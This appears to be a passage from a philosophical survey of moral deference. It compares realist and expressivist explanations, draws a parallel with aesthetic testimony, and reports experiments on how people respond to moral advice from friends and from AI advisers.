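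Hazlett mentions two familiar reasons for valuing these things. Open argument may help a society discover the truth, as John Stuart Mill thought, and collective decisions may be legitimate only if they result from public discussion. He adds a third reason, that people's moral, aesthetic and religious views partly make them who they are. Members of the deferential society would be separate people but not very distinctive ones. Nobody's identity depends on knowing who won the World Cup, so nothing is lost if everyone agrees about that.

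One person's deference has almost no effect on society, but Hazlett compares it to a single piece of litter, which people still object to. One could also object that different groups might preserve diversity by deferring to different experts. Hazlett replies that they still wouldn't discuss the moral questions themselves, and that they would either choose their experts for no good reason or check the experts' records using their own moral judgments. But the man with moral amnesia is a problem for this explanation too, because returning to his old opinion doesn't make his society more uniform, and he can still argue about abortion afterwards.

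Fileva thinks the unease comes from a commitment to "collective moral governance". In many Western societies, people expect every competent adult to help work out what is right, much as they expect citizens to take part in politics. They leave physics to physicists, because they don't think everyone's opinion would help. To keep one another in practice, they discourage remarks such as "I believe the war is just because Beth told me". Fileva uses two soldiers in Shakespeare's *Henry V* to illustrate the attitude they want to discourage. One says they don't know whether the king's cause is just, and the other says they shouldn't ask, since obedience clears them of any crime.

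Hyun gives a realist explanation, that moral deference is unfair and bad for society. The charge of unfairness rests on the ordinary idea that people who benefit from a shared effort should contribute to it. Someone who asks a friend whether eating meat is wrong, to avoid thinking about it herself, benefits from other people's moral reasoning and adds none of her own. Nobody blames small children or drunk people for deferring, because they can't contribute.

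An adviser that is never wrong is a problem for both explanations. If everyone could consult one, nobody would need to help find the moral truth, and a person who used it would leave no extra work for others. If Gary still seems to be doing something wrong, either our habits are slow to adapt or we want more from him than a fair share of the work.

### Deferring to an equal

Davia and Palmira argue that pure moral deference seems odd because it means deferring to an epistemic peer, which would be odd in any field. Two people are epistemic peers about a question if they know the relevant evidence and arguments equally well and are equally intelligent, careful and unbiased. A pure case excludes any difference in factual knowledge and any impairment, so they conclude that the person who defers is giving up her own judgment in favour of an equal's.

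Nobody in the debate about peer disagreement recommends deferring completely to a peer. Some philosophers think you may keep your opinion, and others think you should suspend judgment or meet your peer halfway. Suppose you are 80% confident that eating meat is permissible and your peer is only 20% confident. On the halfway view, you should both move to 50%. Moving all the way to 20% would be complete deference, and it would treat your own thinking as worthless. Davia and Palmira say that if you have never considered the question, then an equal hasn't considered it either, and you have no reason to trust her answer.

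The argument goes wrong at that last step. In the Vegetarian Case, the friend may have spent years studying the ethics of eating meat. If so, she knows the arguments better and isn't a peer, but deferring to her still counts as pure because she knows no more about farming. As Sliwa argues, some people are also better than others at telling fair treatment from unfair when they have the same facts. Davia and Palmira reply that an opponent of realism can't assume that there are moral facts for such a person to know. This may be a good reply to the opponent, but a realist believes in such facts, so she can't use it to explain her own unease. The peer explanation therefore works when people doubt that the adviser is any better than they are. Such doubt is probably common, though it can't apply to Howell's app.

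The table shows how each explanation handles the three things that need explaining.

| Explanation | Why pure deference is rare | Why it seems half-hearted | Why some deference seems harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and right reasons | Weak: few people care that much about understanding | Partial: a view you can't explain is easy to drop | Partial: Cynthia and the drunk man can't work it out now, but Tom and Sara perhaps could |
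| Virtue | Partial: people with ordinary feelings already have many of the answers | Good: the belief comes without feelings or motives | Mostly good, though Peter's need to ask reveals a flaw |
| Authenticity | Good: people hold on to views that define them | Good: the view isn't really theirs | Good: Peter's commitment to opposing sexism is his own |
| Social goods | Weak: few people think about public debate when forming a view | None | Mostly good: these cases take little away from public debate |
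| Fair play | Good, if people criticise one another for shirking | None: a shirker can be sincere | Good: these people can't do the work or have already tried |
| Deferring to an equal | Good: an equal's view is no better than your own | Partial: listeners may doubt that anyone would do it | Good: the advisers are better placed |

The authenticity explanation does best, and the virtue explanation is close behind. Both account for half-heartedness, which seemed to be the strongest evidence for identifying moral judgments with feelings, and a realist can accept either. She can also combine them with other explanations, since deference may be bad in more than one way, as Hazlett notes. A combination is less elegant than Fletcher's single thesis, but sentiment expressivists also need extra assumptions to explain the cases of drunk people and children.

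Any explanation that appeals to values must also account for the unease that remains when people ought to defer. Knutzen answers that reasons often still matter after they are overridden, as when a person who justifiably harms someone still owes an apology.

### Whether there is much to explain

Sliwa thinks that badly chosen examples have misled philosophers. In some, the person shouldn't have needed to ask. In others, the question is too controversial for one friend's answer to settle it. If you buy a painting as a genuine Monet and then discover that distinguished experts disagree about it, you can't settle the matter by picking one of them and believing him. Sliwa thinks the same is true of asking a friend whether it is wrong to eat meat, since the friend may be reliable in general but not on a question that divides thoughtful people. In still other examples, the person has a bad motive.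 A woman who always asks her mother what to do, so that she can blame her mother later, is avoiding responsibility, and so is a scientist who lets his lab partner interpret all the data for the same reason.

Fileva suspects that Sliwa's account leaves no acceptable cases of deference, because a person who defers on an easy question is ignorant, and an adviser on a controversial one is unreliable. But many questions, including Tom and Sara's, are hard without being publicly controversial, and people usually ask about those. Sliwa therefore explains the harmless cases better than anyone else. She would also deny that moral deference is rare, because people take moral advice all the time. It is harder for her to explain why Howell remains uneasy about an app that he assumes is reliable even on controversial questions. If controversy makes deference suspicious only by making advisers unreliable,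 his unease should disappear.

Fileva reports a similar explanation from Daniel Groll and Jason Decker. They say we expect everyone to have a stock of "normal" moral knowledge, such as that it is wrong to burn cats for fun. Someone who relies on testimony for that knowledge has something wrong with him, as he would if he needed to be told that two and two make four. They think relying on testimony for anything more difficult is fine. Fileva answers that people also object to deference about difficult moral questions, and that they expect adults at least to try to reason for themselves first, whereas nobody minds if you let a friend calculate the tip because you can't be bothered. Fileva's answer seems right about the Vegetarian Case, where the person is avoiding the effort, but it isn't an objection to Tom and Sara, who have already tried.

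In *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, Erich Jones (2025) defends a much more radical optimism, arguing that philosophers should take seriously the view that all justification for moral beliefs ultimately comes from testimony. A child who hears from her teacher that Jupiter is the largest planet is justified in believing it, though she knows nothing about the teacher's reliability, and Jones thinks moral testimony can work the same way. His most original argument is that there are no moral prodigies. Some children do mathematics at the level of trained adults, but no child has written anything like Kant's *Groundwork*. This is much more likely if people need instruction to become morally wise than if they can do it by intuition alone.

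An obvious objection to Jones's view is that the first person to say that something was wrong had nobody to learn it from. Jones replies that this is a problem only if testimony has to pass on knowledge the speaker already has, and he thinks we needn't accept that it does. His argument from prodigies is weaker, because moral wisdom may depend on having lived among other people for a long time, which no ten-year-old has done, however gifted. But if Jones were right that moral justification can come only from testimony, adults who took moral claims on trust would be relying on the only source available. Their unease couldn't then be a response to bad evidence, and Jones would still need someone else's explanation of it.

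In *Good as usual*, Williamson (2025) argues that values and norms are much like other features of reality and that we can know about them in similar ways. If so, we should expect moral testimony to be ordinary. In *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, Williamson (2022) suggested that hostility to moral deference may partly reflect the individualism of some Western societies. He imagines a woman of wide experience whose advice in difficult conflicts has nearly always led to results that people later consider fair. Someone might follow her advice without question, and if a critic called him spineless, he could answer that his decision affects others and he owes it to them to get it right. He probably wouldn't understand why her advice was best, but Williamson points out that he might understand no better if he ignored her. People who defer about what is prudent also lack this understanding.

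If the unease is local, that weakens the case for both expressivism and the realist's explanations. Expressivists think that moral judgments are desire-like attitudes everywhere, so they would have to explain why people in some societies defer to elders or scriptures without embarrassment. Fileva has less trouble with this because her explanation is about the customs of particular societies. However, a local reaction isn't necessarily mistaken, since opposition to slavery was once local too.

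McGrath (2026) defended her own explanation against Sliwa and Williamson in *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, a talk at the Australian National University in August. As she describes them, Sliwa attributes the unease to the choice of cases, and Williamson debunks it as a parochial preference for autonomy that calls for therapy more than a theory to justify it. McGrath maintains that the unease is a response to a real loss, because people who defer purely can't do the right thing for the reasons that make it right.

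This gives McGrath an answer to Sliwa even in the harmless cases. Tom and Sara may treat his parents fairly without knowing what makes it fair, and that could be a small loss which a sensible decision outweighs. Sliwa's earlier reply was that their ignorance causes the loss, since they couldn't have acted on reasons they didn't see, whether or not they asked. Sliwa also finds it odd to worry about moral credit in such cases. If a weak swimmer calls to a friend to save a drowning child, nobody asks whether the weak swimmer deserves full credit for the rescue. This is a convincing reply to the charge that deferring is wrong, but McGrath can accept that Tom and Sara should ask and still say that it would have been better if they had seen the reasons for themselves.

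McGrath's answer to Williamson depends on whether the ideal of acting for the right reasons is less parochial than the ideal of autonomy. It may be, since one can admire someone like Ursula, who helps out of concern for others, without caring whether she thinks independently. But Ursula also shows that someone can respond to the right reasons without being able to state them, so McGrath's case is stronger if it rests on what motivates people rather than on what they can explain.

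McGrath also argued that her explanation fares better than Mogensen's and Skarsaune's in a range of cases involving artificial moral advisers. To see how it might, suppose someone builds an adviser that works out what the builder's deepest values imply. Its verdicts would be authentically the builder's, but someone who received only the verdicts still wouldn't know the reasons for them.

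## Aesthetic testimony as a parallel case

Most realist explanations of the unease appeal to something that matters in moral life, such as acting for the right reasons or doing one's share of the thinking. But deference about beauty also seems odd, even though much less is at stake. Reinhardt, in *Aesthetic Realism*, imagines a friend who comes home from an exhibition in Canberra and reports that it includes a dozen Cézannes, a few of them repetitive and others pallid. You can rely on the friend and tell other people that there are a dozen Cézannes. But Reinhardt thinks if you also tell them, in your own voice, that some are pallid, you abuse the meaning of the word.

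Fletcher finds "This painting is beautiful. Ruth told me" as peculiar as the remark about boxing. He doubts that a lack of understanding fully explains this. An artist who relies on other people's taste may deserve less credit for her work, but the remark still sounds odd from someone who never intends to make any art. If one explanation covers both beauty and morality, and only expressivists can give it, then the unease is evidence for their view after all.

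### Kant and the acquaintance principle

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant considered a man who doesn't find a certain poem beautiful. A hundred people may praise it, and he may pretend to agree so that he doesn't seem to lack taste, but their praise won't make him approve of it inwardly. Fletcher traces this to Kant's view that only a particular kind of pleasure in an object can ground a judgment of taste. Hearing that other people felt this pleasure doesn't make you feel it.

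According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment*, Kant held that judgments of taste claim "universal validity". On his view, someone who calls a poem beautiful demands that others respond to it as he does, and isn't only reporting that he enjoys it. The judgment thus rests on a feeling but makes a claim on everyone, and many expressivists think of moral judgments in the same way.

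The best-known modern version of Kant's idea is Richard Wollheim's acquaintance principle. Under this principle, judgments of aesthetic value must be based on first-hand experience of their objects, and one person can pass them on to another only "within very narrow limits". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) describes several disputes about how to interpret it. For instance, you can surely learn something about a painting's beauty from a good photograph, so the principle is too strict if it requires you to stand in front of the original.

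Wollheim said that aesthetic judgments are "unlike judgements of moral knowledge" in this respect, so he would have rejected a complete parallel. He had a point, since "It's a wonderful novel, but I've never read it" sounds odd, whereas "The massacre was wrong, but I wasn't there" doesn't. People can condemn a massacre from a description, but a description of a painting is rarely enough for them to call it beautiful.

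Fletcher's account can explain this difference. He thinks people need enough acquaintance with something to form the relevant feeling about it. Reading about a massacre can make you angry, but reading a list of a painting's colours and shapes won't usually give you the pleasure of looking at it.

### Unavailable and unusable knowledge

Suppose a friend tells you that a film is excellent. In *How to be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony*, Hopkins (2011) takes the distinction he had drawn between two kinds of pessimist about moral testimony and applies it to such cases. On an unavailability account, your friend's word can't give you the knowledge that the film is excellent. On an unusability account, it can, but some further norm forbids you to use that knowledge.

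Hopkins thinks pessimists do better with unusability. Suppose a friend has recommended dozens of films, and you nearly always agreed with her after seeing them. If she calls the next one excellent, her record is good inductive evidence that it is. If she is right and you have no strong reason to expect a bad film, you could come to know that it is excellent, just as you can know that a punctual train will arrive on time. Anyone who still thinks you shouldn't judge the film before seeing it must be objecting to something other than a lack of knowledge.

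Hopkins argues that specialists already follow a norm that can forbid a belief even when it would be knowledge, so such a norm is less strange than it may seem. A chemist may think that a colleague's word offers her knowledge, and as much justification as she could get by working through the problem herself. She may still withhold judgment until she has done the work, because settling such questions is part of her job. The norm can require her to withhold belief, but never to believe something without evidence.

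The acquaintance principle could be a norm of this kind. Another possibility, which Hopkins calls the Requirement, is that people should grasp what makes a thing beautiful before they judge that it is. These norms can conflict. Suppose every pot with a certain shape and glaze is beautiful because of that shape and glaze. You could then work out from a catalogue that a pot you had never seen was beautiful, and you would know why. The Requirement would allow this belief, but the acquaintance principle wouldn't. The Requirement also has an obvious moral counterpart, close to Hills's view, whereas hardly anyone thinks people must witness an action before they condemn it.

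People often choose films on their friends' recommendations, and Hopkins has no objection. You can't watch every film before choosing one, so he thinks the norm doesn't apply until you have seen the one you chose. After that, your friend's opinion should no longer count. If the film leaves you undecided, you should stay undecided rather than let her verdict settle the matter, though Hopkins admits that a determined optimist will disagree.

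Moral deference may follow the same pattern. Tom and Sara had a decision to make and couldn't work out for themselves what was fair, so a friend's verdict was useful. Knutzen's case is different because the person has had twenty years to think about the arctic foxes and still relies on a friend's word.

Hopkins objects to expressivists who say that aesthetic testimony fails because there is no knowledge to pass on, and Hills objects similarly about morality. If there is nothing to find out about a painting, it is hard to see why we should look at it for ourselves. An expressivist can answer that we look to enjoy it. That is a good answer about art, but it doesn't carry over to morality, because people don't think through questions like the death penalty for enjoyment.

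### One explanation for both

The argument from the parallel can be set out like this:

1. Pure deference seems odd about beauty as well as about right and wrong, and in much the same way.
2. Other things equal, one explanation of both is better than a separate explanation of each.
3. If calling something beautiful or wrong expresses a felt response, and people can't easily acquire such responses on someone's word, then we have one explanation of both.
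4. Realists have no explanation that covers both.
5. So the parallel favours expressivism.

Fletcher accepts something close to the first three premises, although Wodak, who defends approval based on testimony in both domains, would dispute the third. But Fletcher rejects the fourth. He imagines someone who is moved by a work of art and is then told by an expert she respects that it is ugly and flawed. She may believe the expert and still be moved. A realist who thinks that beautiful things are those that merit a certain pleasure can say that she now has a feeling she believes the work doesn't merit. Fletcher found the same mismatch in the woman who defers about the death penalty.

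Some explanations cover both aesthetic and moral deference without relying on the difficulty of acquiring feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports C. Thi Nguyen's view that, in art, people mainly value forming judgments rather than getting them right. For Nguyen, someone who defers is like a marathon runner who takes a taxi to the finish line. The same entry describes Bräuer's proposal that deference seems problematic because people are attached to an ideal of aesthetic authenticity. Mogensen makes a similar claim about morality, so authenticity could explain the unease in both domains. Nguyen's explanation is harder to extend to morality, because people usually do care about getting moral questions right. If the runner were carrying medicine to someone at the finish line, getting there would matter more than running, and the runner ought to take the taxi.

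Some expressivist views leave room for testimony about beauty to pass something on. In *Aesthetic Judgments, Evaluative Content, and (Hybrid) Expressivism*, Briesen (2024) argues that a person who says "X is beautiful" both asserts and expresses something. On such a view, a listener could perhaps accept what Ruth asserts about a painting without coming to share what she expresses.

### What expressivists about beauty can explain

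Even within aesthetics, expressivists have had trouble explaining how people should respond to testimony. Robson and Sinclair (2023), in *Speculative Aesthetic Expressivism*, describe three norms that many people find plausible:

- Autonomy: you should never exchange an aesthetic judgment for the opposite one just because other people disagree with you.
- Doubt: their disagreement can be a good reason to become less confident.
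- Re-examine: it can also be a good reason to look or listen again.

This combination of norms doesn't apply to astronomy, where you should reverse your opinion about which planet is closer to the Sun if the experts tell you to. It doesn't seem to apply to pure matters of taste either, since nobody needs to doubt that Lego is fun just because others find it dull. Robson and Sinclair claim only that an expressivist can explain the three norms, not that the norms are correct.

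On the simplest approach, judging a piece of music beautiful consists in responding to it in a certain way as you listen. Other people's opinions can't give you that response, which explains Autonomy. But it is unclear what it would mean to have less confidence in a response. The view also makes it hard to see how anyone could judge a symphony from memory.

Expressivists can avoid these problems by saying that the judgment is a lasting disposition to respond and a disposition to demand the same response from everyone. Suppose you think Holst's *The Planets* is beautiful and a musicologist disagrees. You can't both be making a demand that everyone could meet, so you have some reason to doubt your judgment and listen again. Hopkins pointed out in 2001 that this explanation proves too much, because if several equally competent musicologists disagree with you and one side must be at fault, the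 fault is probably yours.

Some invented numbers make his point clearer. Suppose that you and the musicologists are each right about such pieces 70% of the time, that your errors are independent, and that before anyone gives an opinion the piece is as likely to be beautiful as not. If you say it is beautiful and one musicologist says it isn't, the two opinions cancel out and you should suspend judgment. If three musicologists say it isn't, the probability that it is beautiful becomes:

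(0.7 × 0.3³) / (0.7 × 0.3³ + 0.3 × 0.7³) ≈ 0.16

You should now be about 84% confident that *The Planets* isn't beautiful, which is just what Autonomy forbids.

Cain Todd responded in 2004 that people who make aesthetic judgments invite others to experience the work as they do, rather than demanding that everyone agree, so conflicting judgments can both be appropriate. This protects Autonomy, but if the musicologists' opinion doesn't suggest that you have made a mistake, it gives you no reason to doubt yourself.

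| Expressivist view of aesthetic judgment | Autonomy | Doubt and Re-examine |
|---|---|---|
| A response you are having now | Explained | Unexplained |
| A lasting disposition, with a demand that everyone share the response | Undermined by Hopkins's argument | Explained |
| A lasting disposition, with an invitation to share the response (Todd) | Explained | Unexplained |
| The same, as part of a practice of exploring shared enjoyment (Robson and Sinclair) | Explained | Explained |

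Robson and Sinclair try to escape this trade-off, which resembles the one quasi-realists face about morality, by asking what people gain from talking about art. They suggest that the practice exists to help people find, refine and share enjoyment of things they have experienced for themselves. Suppose Arthur used to find *The Planets* beautiful but now calls it overwrought, only because musicologists do. If someone asks him what is overwrought about it, or how other pieces avoid the fault, he can only say "Ask the musicologists". He can't help anyone explore the music, so people who value such exploration have a reason to discourage judgments like his. But he should still take the musicologists' disagreement seriously and listen again, because he might come to hear the piece as they do.

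This is a plausible account of why people talk about music, but it weakens the argument from the parallel. Robson and Sinclair say their explanation depends on the function of aesthetic practice, not on the claim that aesthetic judgments are non-cognitive. Someone who thinks beauty is an objective property could agree that people discuss music largely to enjoy it together.

They also welcome the fact that their explanation doesn't extend to morality, because expressivists typically think moral practice has a different function, such as coordinating people's attitudes and actions. Deference often helps people coordinate. If two families have to agree on who pays for a wedding, the quickest way may be to accept the verdict of someone they all trust. So an expressivist who adopts this account of aesthetic testimony needs another account of moral testimony, and can no longer claim the advantage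 of a single explanation.

### Deferring about a painting one has seen

Calling a painting beautiful on a critic's word seems odd if you have never seen it. Fletcher points out that it seems at least as odd when a viewer stands in front of the painting, feels nothing, and calls it beautiful because a reliable critic does. Lack of acquaintance with the painting is a natural explanation in the first case, but it can't explain the second, because the viewer is looking at the painting.

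This is a good objection to Hopkins's version of the acquaintance principle, which requires only that a person has experienced the object. It is less effective against Wollheim's version, which requires the judgment to be *based* on the experience, because the viewer bases hers on the critic's word. But then we need to know why an aesthetic judgment must be based on experience. Fletcher's answer is that the experience normally produces the feeling that goes with the judgment.

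The viewer resembles the woman who defers about the death penalty, since both already know what they are judging and it leaves them unmoved. Her case therefore supports a connection between evaluation and feeling in both domains, but it doesn't show that the evaluation *is* the feeling. People often say things like "I'm sure it's a great opera, but it does nothing for me" without seeming confused or insincere. An expressivist could reply that they only mean that critics admire the opera, or that they expect to enjoy it once they know it better. Some do, but others seem to be admitting a limitation of their own.

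### Whether moral deference seems worse

Julia Driver has observed that people seem less willing to believe in moral experts than in art experts. She finds this puzzling because people usually think morality is more objective than beauty. Blanchard used her observation to argue against moral objectivity, on the grounds that if morality were objective, moral deference would be at least as appropriate as aesthetic deference, and it isn't.

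However, the observation is also awkward for anti-realists. If deference seems odd because there is no objective truth to learn, it should seem odder about beauty than about morality. Fletcher's explanation has a similar difficulty. Calling a painting beautiful seems more closely tied to feeling than calling a tax unfair, so we would expect aesthetic deference to seem worse. Driver's own explanation is that it is harder to qualify as a moral expert than as an aesthetic one, and that accepting someone's moral judgment is more serious because people regard moral norms as more binding. Neither point depends on what kind of mental state a moral judgment is.

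The comparison may also be unfair, because people mostly use critics to decide what to see. Someone who goes to a film on a critic's recommendation can make up her own mind afterwards, whereas someone who follows a friend's verdict about whether to end a relative's life support can't try it and see. If we compare judgments instead of decisions, aesthetic and moral deference look less different. "The film is a masterpiece. A critic told me" sounds about as strange as "Watching boxing is wrong. Ruth told me." Driver herself thinks that accepting experts' judgments raises the same worry about autonomy in aesthetics as in morality.

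### Fashion and etiquette

Hyun gives two examples, one of a man who asks his wife whether a jacket is unfashionable and one of a work email, which show that deference can seem fine even where there are standards of correctness. So the parallel between morality and aesthetics can't rest only on both having such standards.

Hopkins's point about specialists suggests one reason for the difference. A fashion designer who asked his wife whether his jackets were any good, and simply believed her, would seem to be neglecting his job. Most of us aren't designers, and nobody expects us to have our own opinions about jackets. If Fileva is right that people expect every adult to help work out what is moral, everyone is in the designer's position when it comes to morality. This explanation also fits etiquette, since most people are content to learn its rules from others.

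Fletcher's explanation fits the jacket better than it fits the email. Suppose the man asks whether the jacket is *ugly* instead of whether it is unfashionable. If he loves how it looks but believes his wife when she says it is ugly, his belief conflicts with his feeling, whereas he could believe her that it is unfashionable and still love it. Deference seems odder when the question is about ugliness, although the jacket, the adviser and his reason for asking are the same, which suggests that the connection with feeling matters. But the email shows that the connection isn't enough to explain the oddness, since rudeness is tied to feeling too.

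Aesthetic testimony therefore supports a link between some evaluations and feelings, but it doesn't favor expressivism in particular. An expressivist can say that the man would be expressing distaste if he called the jacket ugly, while a realist can say that he would be attributing to it a quality that merits distaste. On either view, his wife can more easily tell him that the jacket is ugly than make him dislike it.

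## What experiments show about ordinary reactions to moral testimony

Most of the evidence that pure moral deference seems odd comes from philosophers' reactions. Andow (2019), in *Why don't we trust moral testimony?*, carried out the first experiment on whether other people share them. In October 2016, 301 people completed his online survey on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each answered questions about one randomly chosen subject: whether an action is immoral, a painting is beautiful, or a painting is large.

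Andow asked participants to suppose that a friend tells them, for example, that a particular action is immoral. He then asked whether it is legitimate to rely solely on the friend in forming an opinion, and whether, if they did so, they would *know* that the action is immoral. He asked the same questions about firsthand experience. Participants answered on sliding scales from −100 to 100, and the table gives their average answers.

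| Source and subject | Legitimate to rely on it | Gives knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A friend: the painting is large | −1 | 47 |
| A friend: the action is immoral | −32 | −22 |
| A friend: the painting is beautiful | −48 | −38 |
| Firsthand experience: the painting is large | 47 | 46 |
| Firsthand experience: the action is immoral | 31 | 37 |
| Firsthand experience: the painting is beautiful | 56 | 53 |

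People thought that a friend's word gives as much knowledge of a painting's size as looking at it does, but much less knowledge of morality than firsthand experience does. This is the asymmetry philosophers had reported. The answers about legitimacy support it less clearly. People had doubts about relying solely on a friend even about size, and they were warier of moral opinions than of opinions about size, whether those opinions came from a friend or from firsthand experience. Any extra wariness about a friend's moral verdict, beyond these two effects, was too small to be statistically significant.

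Andow points out that the answers about knowledge are hard to reconcile with Blanchard's view that the fault in moral deference isn't epistemic. If people merely disapproved of deferring, they could still have said that it gives knowledge. But they may have used "know" loosely, to mean something closer to understanding.

The experiment also doesn't quite test pure moral deference. The friend calls "a particular action" immoral without saying what it was, so the deference is impure for the same reason as in Fletcher's case of the cousin. Participants didn't learn whether the friend was a good judge, either. Andow therefore showed that people distrust bare moral verdicts, but not that they would react the same way to the woman who knows all the facts about the death penalty and defers anyway.

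### Disagreement, deception and moral facts

Andow tested three possible reasons for the asymmetry. People may expect more disagreement or deception about morality than about size, or they may doubt that there are moral facts. To measure the first two, he asked, for instance, how often people disagree about whether an action is moral, or pose as good judges of morality when they aren't. To measure the third, he described an argument between John and Fred about whether it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it. Participants rated statements such as that John is right, that Fred is right, and that there is no fact of the matter. In the version about size, the argument was about the Empire State Building, and in the version about beauty, it was about Van Gogh's sunflowers.

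He then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one thing's effect on another runs through a third. In Andow's illustration, studying philosophy might shorten people's lives by making them sedentary. One regression estimates how strongly studying philosophy predicts a sedentary life. Another estimates how strongly a sedentary life predicts an early death, holding constant whether people studied philosophy. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect effect, and the rest of the total effect is the direct effect.

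For disagreement and the legitimacy of relying on a friend, Andow's estimates were:

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

0.28 ≈ 0.18 + (−0.42 × −0.24)

People expected less disagreement about size than about morality (−0.42), and those who expected more disagreement considered it less legitimate to rely on a friend (−0.24). The indirect effect through expected disagreement is about 0.10, or 36% of the total. Deception accounted for 35%. The two percentages can't be added because they come from separate analyses and may partly measure the same thing.

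People's caution about relying on moral testimony may come partly from the ordinary belief that moral advisers disagree and pose as experts. Neither expressivists nor realists need a special theory to explain that. But the asymmetry was clearest in the answers about knowledge, where disagreement and deception each accounted for only about 5% or 6% of it, and Andow couldn't distinguish either effect from zero.

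Doubts about moral facts explained neither result. Participants were more inclined to think there is a fact about whether it is okay to hit people than about whether the Empire State Building is large. If that difference had any effect, it should have made them trust moral testimony more. This is only weak evidence against the view that deference seems odd because people think there is no moral truth to pass on. Andow warns that his examples may have produced the result, since almost everyone condemns hitting people for no reason, while "large" depends on what one compares a building with. Someone might be sure there is a fact about hitting but doubt there is one about eating meat.

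For beauty, by contrast, doubts about whether there is a fact of the matter accounted for 35% of the asymmetry in legitimacy and 17% of the asymmetry in knowledge. But in one of Andow's 2018 studies of aesthetic testimony, the asymmetry was about the same size whether people were more or less inclined to reject the idea that one side in an aesthetic disagreement must be right. In another of those studies, expecting disagreement and deception was associated with a larger asymmetry in knowledge but not in legitimacy, the reverse of what he found later. Andow thinks the studies together make disagreement and deception a plausible part of the explanation, but it would be unwise to rely on any one of the percentages.

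### Eleanor and her friend

In *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, Brick (2024) tested Mogensen's suggestion that moral deference bothers people because it seems inauthentic. The experiments use Eleanor, a character from Hills who enjoys meat but has realised that eating it raises moral issues. A trustworthy friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and in both versions of the story she becomes a vegetarian. In one version she thinks the matter through and reaches the same conclusion as her friend. In the other she asks the friend "rather than thinking further" and believes the answer.

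In the first study, 451 people in the United States each read one version. On a five-point scale, those who read that Eleanor deferred felt less positive about her (2.86 versus 3.60) and were less inclined to agree that she was being true to herself (2.50 versus 3.82). The second study had 901 participants, used seven-point scales, and added two versions in which Eleanor wants to know how to cook meat and her friend recommends a searing pan.

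| What Eleanor does | Feelings about her | True to herself |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks for herself about whether eating meat is wrong | 4.81 | 5.09 |
| Defers about whether eating meat is wrong | 4.11 | 3.59 |
| Looks into how to cook meat for herself | 4.94 | 5.60 |
| Defers about how to cook meat | 4.94 | 4.85 |

Deferring about cooking made Eleanor seem a little less true to herself, but people liked her just as much. When she deferred about morality, she seemed less true to herself and people liked her less. Her case is closer to pure moral deference than Andow's question, since nothing suggests that the friend knows more about farming. The reaction philosophers described does appear here.

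The reaction is mild, though. On a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, people felt roughly neutral on average about the Eleanor who deferred about eating meat. In the first study her score was just below neutral. These results support the asymmetry better than they support the claim that most people find moral deference objectionable in itself.

The cooking case doesn't closely match the moral one either. Eleanor asks her friend *rather than thinking further* only in the moral version, so participants may have rated her lower for laziness. Giving up meat is also a bigger step than changing pans, and participants may have found the advice about pans easier to agree with. Participants' feelings about the two deferring Eleanors differed by 0.83 points before adjustment, but the estimated effect of the moral subject matter was only 0.39 after Brick controlled for participants' own views about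 meat or cooking.

Brick also used mediation analysis. In the first study, Eleanor's deferring lowered people's feelings about her by an estimated 0.72 points, and judgments about whether she was true to herself accounted for 0.53 of those points. The authenticity explanation did much better here than the disagreement and deception explanations did in Andow's experiment.

Such an analysis can't establish that people liked Eleanor less *because* she seemed inauthentic. Brick randomly assigned participants to read that she deferred, so we can be fairly confident that deferring affected both ratings. But Brick didn't randomly assign participants to think her inauthentic. They may have disliked her for being lazy, and that dislike may have made them reluctant to call her true to herself. The analysis would give much the same result. A third factor could also affect both ratings. For example,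 people who prize independent thinking might rate her lower on each. Andow's example is that people who are already ill might take up philosophy, which would link philosophy with early death even if studying it harmed nobody.

Some evidence suggests that approval influences judgments of authenticity. People who agreed that eating meat is wrong were more likely to say that Eleanor was being true to herself. Brick adjusted for this, but it isn't possible to adjust for every reason someone might like her. A better test would vary how authentic the deference is. Some participants could read that Eleanor asked a friend who knows her values well what those values imply about eating meat, and others that the friend relied on the friend's own values. If authenticity is what matters, people should mind Eleanor's deference much less in the first version.

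It is also unclear what participants meant by "true to herself". Brick considers three possibilities. People may think that a person's moral outlook is the core of who she is. They may want people to stand out, though then deferring about a controversial subject should bother them less than deferring about an uncontroversial one. Or they may suspect Eleanor of passing off someone else's view as her own to win approval. An expressivist could add that she seems inauthentic because she hasn't acquired the attitude that the judgment consists in. Testing that would require asking participants whether Eleanor *really thinks* that eating meat is wrong. If they said that she doesn't, the simplest expressivists' prediction would be right. If they said that she does but that the view isn't truly hers, Mogensen's explanation would fit better.

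### Following a bare verdict

Fletcher thinks that people rarely form moral judgments on testimony alone. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) report an experiment in which many people seemed to do so. Participants had to say whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Some first read a recommendation, without an argument, from an unnamed "moral advisor". Of those advised to push, 78% said that pushing was right, compared with 19% of those advised not to. Adding an argument made no significant difference.

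These people knew all the relevant facts, and the adviser gave them only a verdict. Those who followed the bare advice rated the adviser's moral authority at only 2.83 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find a hard dilemma distressing and welcome any way out of it.

The survey doesn't show that people easily acquire moral feelings on someone's word. It took about five minutes and didn't measure whether participants felt indignant at people who wouldn't push, or whether they still held the view a week later. An undecided person can tick "right" because of a recommendation without forming a settled moral view. But if Fletcher's thesis is about sentiments alone, it no longer predicts that people will resist moral advice when they answer questions like this one.

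The results are also compatible with Brick's, because people can disapprove of something and still do it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, note that participants in earlier experiments generally found it problematic to rely entirely on other people's moral advice. Yet in their own work on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle when a stranger offers more, recommendations without reasons changed people's judgments as much as recommendations with good reasons did. Obviously bad reasons made the advice less persuasive. Perhaps people notice what is odd about deferring when they read about Eleanor, but not when they face a decision themselves.

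### Whether ordinary people doubt moral truth

The No-Truth Account assumes that people sense a lack of moral truth. Even if they do, Hyun's dilemma leaves anti-realists little to gain, but what people think about moral truth is still worth knowing.

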